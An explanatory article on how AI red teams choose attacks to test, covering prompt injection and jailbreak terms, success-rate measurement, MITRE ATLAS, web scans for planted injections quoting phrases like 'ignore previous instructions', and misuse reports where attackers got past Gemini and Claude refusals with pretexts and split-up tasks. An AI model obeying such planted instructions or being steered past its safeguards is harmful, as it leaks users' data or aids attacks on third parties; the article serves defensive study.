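# How AI red teams choose which attacks to build and test

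## Why a red team cannot test every attack

An AI red team attacks an AI system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. The team may be made up of people, programs, or people directing programs. Its target may be a bare language model, a chatbot built on one, or an agent, which is a model that can also take actions such as reading email, browsing the web, or running code. The practice is young. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of it as structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's help, but also reports that the field has no consensus on its scope or on how to assess the results.

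Red teams usually aim for coverage. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, uses the word to mean a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". No team achieves this, mostly because there are too many possible attacks to test, so every team selects some, on purpose or by habit. One red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) was in a group that worked from a fixed list of keywords, which limited the harms it could assess.

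### The basic terms

Take a baking website with a chat assistant. The owner has told the assistant to keep the winning recipe of Saturday's competition secret.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's widely used taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025) groups attacks on language models by who carries them out. Sometimes the attacker is the system's own user. In a jailbreak, the user's input gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A contestant might try this by asking the assistant for a short play in which a baker recites the winning recipe. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that compete with the owner's, for example that the house rules have changed and the assistant must now answer only in rhyme. A single message can be both.

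Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who never has to talk to the assistant. For example, a manufacturer posts a product review containing a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to recommend a certain cake tin. A visitor who asks for a summary of the reviews then gets an advertisement. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. It often harms the innocent user. Agents that read strangers' emails and web pages encounter such text constantly. The draft successor to the taxonomy, which NIST (2026) released for comment in November, focuses on attacks against agents.

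Role play is an attack family, which is a general method of attack. A template is a reusable wording of the role play, with blanks for the character and the secret. The filled-in template, sent to this assistant, is a variant.

A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill, time and money they have. The contestant wants the recipe before Saturday and has a free account, one evening and no technical training. The tin manufacturer only needs to be able to post a review, and doesn't need an account with the assistant.

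The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under a stated test procedure. If the assistant gives the recipe away in 5 plays out of 20, the rate is 25%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rate depends on the procedure. Suppose a request gets past the safeguards once in a hundred tries. The chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on each try. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, that is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison, discussed in the paper, in which one method got 392 sampled responses per request and the other got one. The reported rates were 89% and 31%, but with such unequal sampling they are little evidence of which method is better.

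A follow-up experiment is more relevant to a team deciding what to build. Researchers sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, 50 times each at a very high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 engineered jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that much of the engineering achieved little more than repeating the unaltered requests would have.

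### From 30 attacks to 60,000 tests

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a benchmark from October, gives realistic numbers for the size of the problem. It uses a fixed library of 30 published attacks and the 100 forbidden requests of a public test set, JailbreakBench. One of its target models faces those attacks under four defence settings: no defence, a filter that detects harmful text, a method that checks whether the model's answers stay consistent when the prompt is slightly scrambled, and a method that tries to reconstruct what the user was really after. Now let each attack come in five wordings, such as plain, translated, encoded, and wrapped in two kinds of role play:

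30 attacks × 5 wordings × 100 requests × 4 defences = 60,000 combinations

The benchmark is based on the premise that a result from one setting often doesn't carry over to another. An attack that succeeds against one pairing of model and defence may fail against a different pairing, so testing each attack once, under one defence, can be misleading. But running a whole library of attacks in every setting is often prohibitively expensive, or even infeasible, according to the benchmark's paper.

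The figure of 60,000 combinations is low. Testing three models instead of one raises it to 180,000, and testing in ten languages raises it to 1.8 million. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a single attempt is weak evidence, and making ten attempts at each combination brings the total to 18 million. Conversations of several turns add even more possibilities because an attacker who chooses among four moves at each of five turns has 1,024 possible conversations for every request. Public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, which lists attack techniques against AI systems, help a team organise the families of attacks, but each family still contains many variants.

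### Where the effort goes

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, divides red teaming into eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026): planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence (keeping access once inside), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Only exploitation and persistence are attack phases.

For choosing between attacks, a different split is handier, by what each additional attack costs the team:

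- Building: turning an idea or a published paper into something that works on this target.
- Running: sending the prompts and paying for the computing time.
- Judging: deciding, response by response, whether the attack succeeded.
- Sorting: merging duplicates, grading severity, and working out which findings share a cause.
- Fixing: changing the model, its filters or the product around it, then testing again.

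Running attacks used to take a lot of skilled labour, and for some targets it now takes very little. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain English, picks attacks from a catalogue, writes the code, runs it and records the results. All three researchers work at Dreadnode, the company that makes the tool. They used it to attack Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025, with 68 goals covering harmful content and biased output. They used three attack types and five "transforms", or ways of rewording a prompt, one of which left the prompt unchanged. The agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 individual attempts. The run took about three hours, and no human wrote any code. Building such a workflow by hand takes weeks, according to the paper.

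That is about 225 attacks an hour. At the same pace, the 60,000 combinations would take eleven days, which a well-funded team could manage. But Dreadnode's catalogue holds more than 45 attack strategies and more than 450 transforms. Combining all of those with 100 requests and four defences gives 8.1 million combinations, which would take about four years. Many of the pairings make no sense, since an audio transform does nothing for a text attack, for example, and a team can rent more machines. Even so, the case study did not test every combination in its own much smaller set. Its 68 goals, three attack types and five transforms allow 1,020 combinations, and the agent ran 674 attacks.

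The three hours also somewhat overstate the method's speed. Llama Scout was an easy target, since attacks succeeded 80% of the time without any rewording. Attacks that meet more resistance take more trials, and the type that met the most needed an average of 25.4 per goal, compared with 9.4 and 8.6 for the other two. The test covered only a chat model, with no inbox, tools or web pages for anyone to tamper with. Dheekonda and colleagues estimate that a full engagement would take days.

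### The costs that remain

Judging is the most troublesome of these because it appears to be solved. The Dreadnode agent scored its own results automatically, with one model as both attacker and judge, and the headline success rate was 85%, which matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks. But the same results list only 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%) and 20 partial ones, with 253 refusals. If each finding belongs to one attack, at least 152 findings must have been refusals, which is exactly the number the system graded as low severity. The 59.5% figure is therefore the better measure of how often the target model did what it was forbidden to do.

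Automated judges disagree with each other too. When *MultiBreak* (2026) scored the same benchmark with two recently released judges, the attack success rates for two of the target models differed by about 30%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that the judges performed near chance when the attacks or target models differed from those developers had validated them on. Red teaming creates this mismatch because a new attack tends to produce odd-looking output.

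Such errors would matter less if they fell evenly. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out what happens when they don't. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × a + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − a)

If attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, a judge that is 80% accurate on both can still make one system look clearly less safe. If the judge catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, the measured success rate is 0.46. If it catches 90% on the second and wrongly flags 30%, the measured rate is 0.60. The same error can distort comparisons between attacks. Attacks that append strings of gibberish may make the target ramble, and some judges misclassify rambling as compliance. A team that ranks attacks by measured success may then favor those that its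 judge wrongly counts as successful.

People can check the judge's decisions and, in Dreadnode's tool, overrule them, but cheaper computing does not reduce the time this takes. If a reviewer needs five minutes per finding, checking the 573 findings would take about 48 hours, sixteen times as long as the run that produced them.

The same people also have to sort the findings. Few of those 573 findings can be separate flaws. The two transforms that gave the model a persona or a special mode succeeded every time, across many goals, which looks like one or two weaknesses found repeatedly. An engineer needs to hear about each weakness once, with good examples. Reducing hundreds of findings to a short list of weaknesses takes judgement about their causes, which success rates don't provide.

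Fixing flaws probably takes more resources than any other step, although none of these studies estimates how much. Some flaws can be fixed by retraining the model and others by adding a filter. For the rest, it is sensible to assume that the model will misbehave and to keep sensitive data and risky actions out of its reach, which NIST suggests as an alternative to making the model itself more robust. Each of these changes creates a new defence setting, which adds 15,000 combinations to the grid above, and the old results may no longer hold. Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of breaking and fixing, and Dheekonda and colleagues cite the outcome as evidence that models stay vulnerable to new techniques even after several rounds.

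Published attacks are getting easier to build. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), the source of the 30-attack library, turns research papers into runnable code. It instructs a model to compare the code with the paper component by component and revise the code until nothing is missing. But a person or program still has to think of any attack that nobody has published. Indirect injections also need a test environment with a mailbox, planted web pages, and tools with realistic permissions.

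This spending does not make the results certain. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could do, and the 392-try calculation shows how much an attacker can achieve through persistence alone. A test also describes a system on one date, and both the system and the attacks on it change.

### What a ranking has to answer

Machine time is now the least expensive part of red teaming, so a team that picks attacks by what it can run will pick far more than its skilled staff can handle. Those people have to design new attacks, check doubtful judgements, and find and fix the causes of failures. The team ranks attacks to decide how to use their time, and to do so it has to answer three questions about each candidate.

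Some attacks are more likely to be tried than others. The contestant might well ask for the play. Hardly anyone would spend a month and a rack of processors computing a string of gibberish to learn a cake recipe, though people might for something more valuable. An attack's success rate doesn't measure how likely people are to try it, because it describes what happens after someone has decided to attack.

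Two attacks could have the same success rate but do different amounts of harm, so a red team also has to consider what happens if an attack works. Tricking an assistant into leaking a recipe does little damage, but the same trick costs money every time it works on an assistant that can issue refunds. A planted review can mislead every visitor who asks for a summary.

In decision theory, the value of information is how much learning something is expected to improve a later choice. A test has no such value if its result wouldn't change what we do, however alarming that result is. If the website's owner has already decided to keep the recipe out of the assistant's reach until Saturday, it isn't worth spending an afternoon testing even a jailbreak that works every time.

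## What catalogues of attack techniques can and cannot rank

To find out what attackers are likely to try, a red team can start with a catalogue of what people have already tried. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps two such catalogues. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS, which MITRE modelled on ATT&CK, covers attacks on AI.

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or getting data out. A technique is a way of achieving it, and some techniques divide into sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defence, linked to the techniques it may help against. A case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, traces 14 of the 16 tactics to ATT&CK. The other two are AI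 Model Access, which covers how an attacker gets to query a model or obtain its weights, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

Release 2026.05 of MITRE ATLAS has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to MITRE (2026), or about 170 methods including sub-techniques. It also has 57 case studies, and EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) lists 35 mitigations. ATT&CK is much larger. Its October release has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

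ATLAS is growing fast, though. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, so it gained nearly 60 methods in eight months. Many of the additions come from Secure AI, a programme that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with 16 member organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit the programme with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. It has also produced playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, which should make those tests easier to build.

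ATLAS's list of 170 methods helps keep a team from forgetting a whole family of attacks. But ATLAS arranges the methods by stage of attack, which gives a team no reason to test one before another.

### Three levels of evidence

Since September 2025 the ATLAS data have included a "maturity" level for techniques, which is the nearest thing in the catalogue to a ranking. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three levels by the evidence behind a technique's use:

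- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has been effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

ATLAS's website now has a filter for these levels, which Cunningham and Dotter say lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". MITRE's release notes don't give the number of techniques at each level, but a team can count them in the public data file for whichever release it uses.

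The maturity levels record whether something has ever happened. A single incident makes a technique realized, and further incidents don't change its level. A technique must have worked to count as feasible or demonstrated, but to count as realized it only needs to have been used by an attacker. The definitions also don't include a way to lower a technique's level when attackers abandon it. Sorting by maturity therefore gives a red team three groups of techniques, with no ranking within each group.

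I would not dismiss the piles, however, is what a sensible defender might reply, and there is something in it.

A team that knows nothing about its own attackers could reasonably look first at techniques that have been used in real incidents, because an incident shows that somebody thought the attack was worth the effort, while a published experiment shows only that it is possible.

### Filtering the list for an email assistant

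Suppose the baking website gives its assistant an inbox. It now reads entrants' emails, looks up their records and sends replies.

One ATLAS case study comes close to this. In June 2025 researchers at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, built a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one built by the consultancy McKinsey. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, describes the attack. The researchers worked out how to identify an inbox that an agent manages. They used prompt injections to learn what information and tools the agent had, then wrote a prompt that made it fetch private customer data and send it out through its own email tool.

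The same route through the baking site's assistant would use at least these techniques:

| What the attacker does | ATLAS technique | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and refines an instruction | LLM Prompt Crafting | Realized |
| Gets the assistant to follow it | LLM Prompt Injection | Realized |
| Learns what the assistant knows and can do | Discover AI Agent Configuration | At least demonstrated |
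| Makes it look up entrants' records | Data from AI Services | At least demonstrated |
| Makes it use its tools | AI Agent Tool Invocation | At least demonstrated |
| Makes it email the records out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | At least demonstrated |

The two "realized" labels come from the ATLAS records. "At least demonstrated" is an inference from MITRE's definitions, because Zenity did these things to a realistic system and a real incident may since have raised the level. Other techniques apply if the assistant has a memory or holds passwords. For instance, an attacker might plant false material in the memory, which ATLAS calls AI Agent Context Poisoning.

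If the team's filter keeps every technique rated demonstrated or better, all six stay. If it keeps only realized techniques, prompt crafting and prompt injection certainly stay, and the other four steps depend on those two. The stricter setting could do damage by removing the later steps, because the team would then test whether the assistant obeys a planted instruction but not whether it can be made to give away people's addresses.

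Almost every decision that costs the team time is still open. The instruction could go in the subject line, the body, the signature, an attachment or a quoted earlier message. With 20 templates, eight actions that the tools allow and four defence settings, that makes

5 places × 20 templates × 8 actions × 4 defences = 3,200 variants

All of these fall under LLM Prompt Injection. ATLAS divides it into direct, indirect and triggered injection (a user's action or a system event sets off a triggered injection). These categories don't help a red team choose between a polite request in a signature and an encoded one in an attachment. HiddenLayer, a security firm, calls prompt injection a "catch-all term" and argues that existing frameworks don't adequately capture the distinct techniques it covers. The firm made this argument while introducing its own taxonomy, but the 3,200 variants support it.

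A finer catalogue would still be limited, because a technique can keep working after the prompts that made it known stop working. Microsoft fixed the flaw that Zenity reported, and Zenity's prompts no longer work, though others might. The exercise is still good evidence that the technique is possible, but it helps little in choosing which prompts to run today.

Scoring each entry doesn't necessarily help either. PromptRiskDB gives prompt injection a "priority score" of 118, and its *LLM Prompt Crafting* entry shows 210 for the crafting step. But a red team has to write an injection before testing it, so both scores belong to the same test.

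### Scoring techniques by prevalence, choke point and actionability

Defenders of ordinary networks have the same difficulty with ATT&CK, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has published a method for ranking its techniques, called Top ATT&CK Techniques. The method gives each technique three scores. The Center's *Top Attack Technique Methodology* sets out the calculations.

Prevalence is how often attackers have used the technique, with recent use counting for more. Each sighting adds a weight that depends on its age:

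prevalence = w(age of first sighting) + w(age of second sighting) + …

The weight of each sighting is 1 for a set number of days, then declines to a minimum. If the minimum is 0.1, a technique with 100 old sightings at that weight scores 10 and ranks below one with 12 sightings from last month, which scores 12.

A handful of techniques account for most sightings, so dividing every score by the largest would push nearly all the others towards zero. To avoid this, the method caps the scores. In the Center's example, every technique at or above the 90th percentile scores 1, and the rest are fractions of the score at that percentile. The cap makes the most common techniques tie. With 184 techniques in the data, about 18 would share the top score, although one may be many times as common as another.

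A choke point is a technique that many attacks pass through. To score a technique, analysts count the techniques that can come just before and just after it, convert each count to a scale from 0 to 1, and take a weighted average. Process injection, which runs malicious code inside a legitimate program, scores high because many techniques lead to it and many can follow. Defacing a website scores low because it usually ends the attack. The Center calls this part of the method "highly subjective" because its staff worked out the connections by reading threat reports.

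Actionability is how much a defender can do about the technique. It combines the number of publicly available detection rules with the number of security controls, which the method calls mitigations:

actionability = w_d × (detections ÷ 100) + w_m × (mitigations ÷ 55)

Detection counts above 100 and mitigation counts above 55 add nothing to the score. To set the weights, the user decides how many detections one mitigation is worth. If one mitigation is worth two detections, then w_m ÷ 55 has to be twice w_d ÷ 100, and since the weights must add up to 1, w_d is about 0.48 and w_m about 0.52. A technique with 50 detections and 11 mitigations then scores 0.24 + 0.10, or 0.34. A technique with no mitigations scores at most about 0.48, however many detections it has.

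CrowdStrike, a security company that sponsored the project, explains that the overall score combines the three components, each with a different weight. A calculator then adjusts the ranking to an organisation's operating systems, controls and monitoring.

Actionability is the component that fits red teaming least well. The Center gives the example of the rootkit, a tool for hiding an intruder's presence, for which it found no detections or mitigations in the collections it searched. It concludes that defenders should usually focus on other techniques. This reasoning partly applies to testers too, because a test has little value if nobody can act on the result. But an AI product's owner can often take steps that a count of public controls leaves out, such as removing the assistant's permission to send email. A team that chose tests by actionability would also favour attacks that already have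 many defences, and might never discover that a rare attack succeeds.

The method also has no score for harm. Microsoft, another partner in the project, lists "Damage Impact" among the measures that still need work.

Rankings like this go out of date as well. The project drew on 22 ransomware attacks for its ransomware top ten, and the version CrowdStrike printed puts "Data Encrypted for Impact", or locking up the victim's files, first. The security firm Picus Labs later analysed more than 1.1 million malicious files from 2025 and found that this technique had declined by 38%, according to Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026). Attackers had moved towards staying hidden.

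### A million sightings and 57 case studies

The prevalence scores drew on 1.1 million sightings of 184 ATT&CK techniques between April 2019 and July 2021, an average of about 6,000 per technique, though the distribution is very uneven. ATLAS has 57 case studies for about 170 techniques and sub-techniques. One case study can involve many techniques, but these numbers are still too small to give meaningful frequencies.

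Many of the 57 case studies may also not be attacks in the ordinary sense. CyberDefenders describes them as "real attacks on real systems", yet its guide opens with one in which Microsoft's red team attacked Microsoft's own model. MITRE (2023) says more carefully that ATLAS draws on both observed attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. Individual records show which kind each case is. The Zenity case is labelled "exercise", even though it appears under a technique whose maturity is listed as realized. Someone who read only that case study could easily mistake a researcher's method for one that criminals have used.

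Some of the entries describe real attacks that caused large losses. MITRE's 2023 fact sheet mentions one on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of more than $77 million. A team can set aside the exercises and study the real attacks for ideas about motive and method. But it can't use the number of case studies to measure how often attackers use a technique, because that number partly depends on what researchers have chosen to demonstrate.

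In ordinary security, companies count the attacks they observe every year. Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026) announces an annual report based on more than 110,000 detected threats, and Picus mapped 15.5 million hostile actions to ATT&CK. There appears to be no similar public count for attacks on AI systems, although researchers have started to measure prompt injections planted on the web.

MITRE's Secure AI launched an incident-sharing initiative, and *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) describes plans to circulate anonymised information about attacks and failures. In February 2026 MITRE also investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) explains that the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and deduced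 which techniques were choke points, meaning steps that many attack routes share. This is the closest ATLAS has come to the ATT&CK method, but "Likeliest" in the title overstates the finding, because a team can identify a choke point without knowing how often anyone takes those routes.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published something that looks more like a sightings record. It extracted 13,873 actions from accounts it had identified up to March 2026 and mapped them to 482 ATT&CK techniques. These are cases of people using AI to attack other things, so they are little help in estimating how often people attack the AI itself. They do show that an AI company can turn its own misuse records into counts once it has a catalogue of techniques.

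A red team could apply two of the three Top ATT&CK criteria to AI today. ATLAS links techniques to mitigations, which would give a rough actionability score, and analysts could trace choke points by hand. In the baking example, they would probably pick prompt injection, since the other harms follow from it, and perhaps the email tool, since stolen records are sent out through it. Both would be good places to test a defence. There is no data for the third criterion, prevalence. Using maturity instead would give a technique seen once the same score as one that attackers use every day.

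### Techniques that nobody reports

Even a large set of sightings can mislead. A Center for Threat-Informed Defense report on a later round of data, with more than a million events, warns that these are events somebody found, "not necessarily all attacks that occurred". A technique may become more common in the data only because defenders have got better at detecting it. Most of the events came from automated tools, and nobody checked them by hand. Labelling is also partly a matter of opinion. If an intruder uses a stolen account to run a program through PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, one analyst may file the event under PowerShell and another under Valid Accounts.

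Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* gives an idea of how many techniques public statistics leave out. The security research firm took 22 public sources of ATT&CK statistics from 2022 and 2023, converted them to one version of the catalogue and removed duplicates. Together, the sources left out 36% of the techniques and 85% of the sub-techniques.

A technique may be missing from reports because attackers hardly ever use it, in which case a red team can save time by not testing it, or because nobody notices or records its use. Cyentia's results offer some support for the second explanation. Firms that respond to incidents or manage clients' security reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources relying only on automated data or public information. The firms' clients may face different attackers, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable.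 Still, a gap that large suggests that a technique's absence from a report depends heavily on who was looking and how closely.

The 85% figure matters more for choosing tests, because a red team has to build something specific and reports mostly give only the general category. The Center's planned update of Top ATT&CK Techniques may not fix this. According to *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026), the update will take its prevalence data from public vendor threat reports, the same sort of source in which Cyentia found the gaps.

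ATLAS probably has larger gaps because it is younger and its contributors have their own interests. MITRE developed the agent techniques it added in September 2025 with Zenity, a company that secures agents. This is a sensible way to get expert help, but the catalogue then grows fastest where contributors are already working. ATLAS gained nearly 60 methods over the following eight months. Attackers can hardly have invented all of them in that time, so some must have been usable before a team could find them in ATLAS.

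Attacks on AI can also be hard to notice. A ransomware victim knows they have been attacked, but if an email causes the baking assistant to forward an entrant's address, the entrant may never find out. The only trace may be in the logs of the website or the company that runs the model. A jailbreak in a private chat may have no victim to report it. Before a red team drops a technique because ATLAS lists no incident for it, the team should consider who would have noticed an incident and whether that person would have had any reason to tell MITRE.

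## What real attackers have been seen to do

A red team can learn from ATLAS that someone has used a technique, but it needs field data to learn how often attackers use it. Researchers have searched the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems, and AI companies publish reports on people they catch misusing their models.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most detailed public count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

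Their search used 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They collected known wordings, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapped in synonyms to produce more. Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches. They sorted matches in groups when the context was the same and one by one when it was unclear. Of the 27,860 matches in the archive, 12,075 were real instructions to an AI.

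The paper reports 15,387 injections in total. Of these, 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which the researchers queried for the same phrases. These results are useful as examples, but they can't show how common injections are, because the researchers only retrieved pages that already matched. Only the archive data can show prevalence. Its 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, which is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

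Most of the injections reuse a small set of wordings. Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections into 363 templates, and 54 of those templates cover 95% of the injections. The most common template, with 3,504 injections, tells the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

A red team could run all 54 templates in an afternoon, but the 95% figure depends heavily on how many pages a few sites have. Four of the ten most widespread templates each appear on only one host, and one of those four accounts for 1,262 injections. Probably, the site's owner added it once and the site's software copied it onto hundreds of pages.

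Counting hosts helps, though not always. Another template appears on 1,018 hosts, and 1,017 hosts send a custom header called X-LLM, a line of technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. The nearly equal counts more likely reflect a shared server setting than a thousand people having the same idea. Another 144 templates appeared only once. Any injections written for a particular victim are more likely to be among those 144 than among the 54.

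### Site owners against scrapers

The researchers also labelled each injection by what it seemed to be for. These are the main groups:

| What the text tries to do | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce garbage | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Stop reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
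| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Get the AI to run or repeat a harmful command | 157 | 24 |
| Extract secrets or the system's instructions | 13 | 10 |

An injection can have several labels, so the rows add up to more than the total.

Khodayari and colleagues class the first row as offensive, but a reader who runs a website might dispute that label. Site operators published 78% of the injections, and the usual targets of the garbage requests include scrapers, which are programs that copy a site's content in bulk. An owner who tells scrapers to return random numbers is probably trying to spoil the copy rather than attack somebody's assistant, although an innocent visitor's assistant may read the instruction too.

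Only the last three rows cover clearly hostile injections. They total at most 1,691, or 11% of all injections, and nearly all of those are promotion. At most 170, about 1% of all injections, involve harmful commands or theft.

Even fewer of these injections are relevant to a particular product. The baking website's assistant reads reviews that strangers post on the site, so the threat is a visitor like the tin manufacturer, and headers on other people's servers don't matter. Only 220 injections in the archive came from users' comments and posts, on 81 hosts. Another 2,124 were in material that people publish on someone else's platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. A red team for the baking site should give those two groups far more weight than the random-number headers, even though the headers outnumber them.

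The team also can't ignore theft, even though the researchers found only 13 cases. Those cases and the harmful commands mainly target customer-support agents, which may be able to look up customers' records. The baking assistant became such an agent when its owner gave it an inbox. Common Crawl doesn't contain anyone's email, so the count leaves out any attacks sent that way.

### How often models obeyed

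To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct ones, with one web page for each. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats: the text alone, the page's HTML code, the server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. People checked the answers from all 5,200 runs.

The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The often-quoted 8% is the average for three small models given the text alone, about 24 of 300 runs, so one of them may have followed it more often. The two commercial models in the test followed it in 5 of 800 runs.

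The rate varied a lot with format. Across all 13 models, it was 3.9% for text alone, 1.1% for HTML and for snapshots, and 0.2% for the full response. The researchers' explanation is that HTML shows the model that the instruction was in a hidden element or a comment. Converting the page to text removes those clues, so the instruction looks like part of the article. For a red team, this means testing the page in the format the product feeds to its model.

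Part of the difference comes from failed runs rather than from models resisting the injections. The longer formats didn't fit into some models' memory, and 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the full-response runs ended in errors. Headers may also have affected the results. They hold about half of all the injections, but only the full response includes them. If some of the 100 sampled injections came from headers, the models never saw those in the other three formats, which would partly explain the low rates.

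In six runs, the model warned that the page contained a malicious instruction and then followed the instruction. An automated judge that counts a warning as a successful defence would wrongly score all six as successes.

The experiment tested only summaries, and none of the models had tools, so it can't show whether an agent would send an email or delete a file. The rate might be lower for dangerous instructions, since a model may follow an instruction about random numbers but refuse to delete files. It might be higher for an injection tuned against a particular product, but few of these authors seem to have done that.

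An assistant reading pages from the archive at random would meet an injected page about once in 124,000 pages and, at the 3.9% rate, obey one about once in three million. These odds are reassuring about chance encounters but much less so about attacks, because an attacker can target a particular assistant by sending its user a link to an injected page.

The injections tend to last. The researchers looked up the same pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier already had an injection then. A red team that builds a test set from these injections won't have to replace it every month.

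### Google's scan of the same archive

Google published a similar search in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It also used Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. The team searched for well-known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand.

Most of what Google found was pranks, attempts to get better treatment from AI search tools, notes to help AI summarise a page properly, and efforts to keep AI agents out. One site lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. Some pages carried commands to delete all the files on the visitor's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google found few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website author's experiment.

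Google's most useful finding for a red team is that it saw no significant use of the theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. This negative result deserves some trust because a search for known phrases is likely to find copies of published prompts, provided that those prompts were on the search list. By early 2026, publishing an attack evidently hadn't been enough to make people plant it across the web.

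The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google interprets this as growing interest among attackers and expects attacks to increase in scale and sophistication. But it reports only the relative change, so the number of cases could have risen from 2,500 to 3,300 or from 25 to 33. A single website adding a few pages could easily account for the smaller increase.

Both studies found that crude injections are common and serious ones rare, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because they searched the same archive, Common Crawl, a few months apart and with the same kind of phrase list. Both would have missed any injection that Common Crawl doesn't hold or that uses unfamiliar wording.

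### How people get past the safeguards of AI companies

The companies that run AI models see different evidence because they can read what their customers type, at least when something makes them look. Most of the people in their reports were using AI to attack somebody else, but they first had to get the model to help, so the reports also document jailbreaks by people with real goals.

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes attackers who copied jailbreaks from the internet and changed a few words, without success. By November, attackers were using pretexts instead. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, describes attackers who posed as students in hacking contests or as security researchers. Joyce, who runs the group, describes one case in more detail. After Gemini refused a request,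 the attacker successfully presented the task as a hacking contest exercise, then used the same pretext for weeks. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that a China-linked attacker and an Iranian group were among those using such pretexts.

The same month, Anthropic reported a more ambitious case, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The operators had persuaded Claude that it was testing defences for a security firm, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

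OpenAI had described a similar method in its October 2025 misuse report. OpenAI's models refused openly malicious requests from Russian-speaking malware developers. The developers then asked for separate pieces of code, each with legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere.

The usual way of testing works poorly when an attacker splits up a task. A test set such as JailbreakBench contains requests that a model should refuse, but the model may be right to answer every request in a split-up task. A red team that scores the replies one by one would then find no failures. To see the problem, it would have to look at the whole sequence or at what the attacker could build from it.

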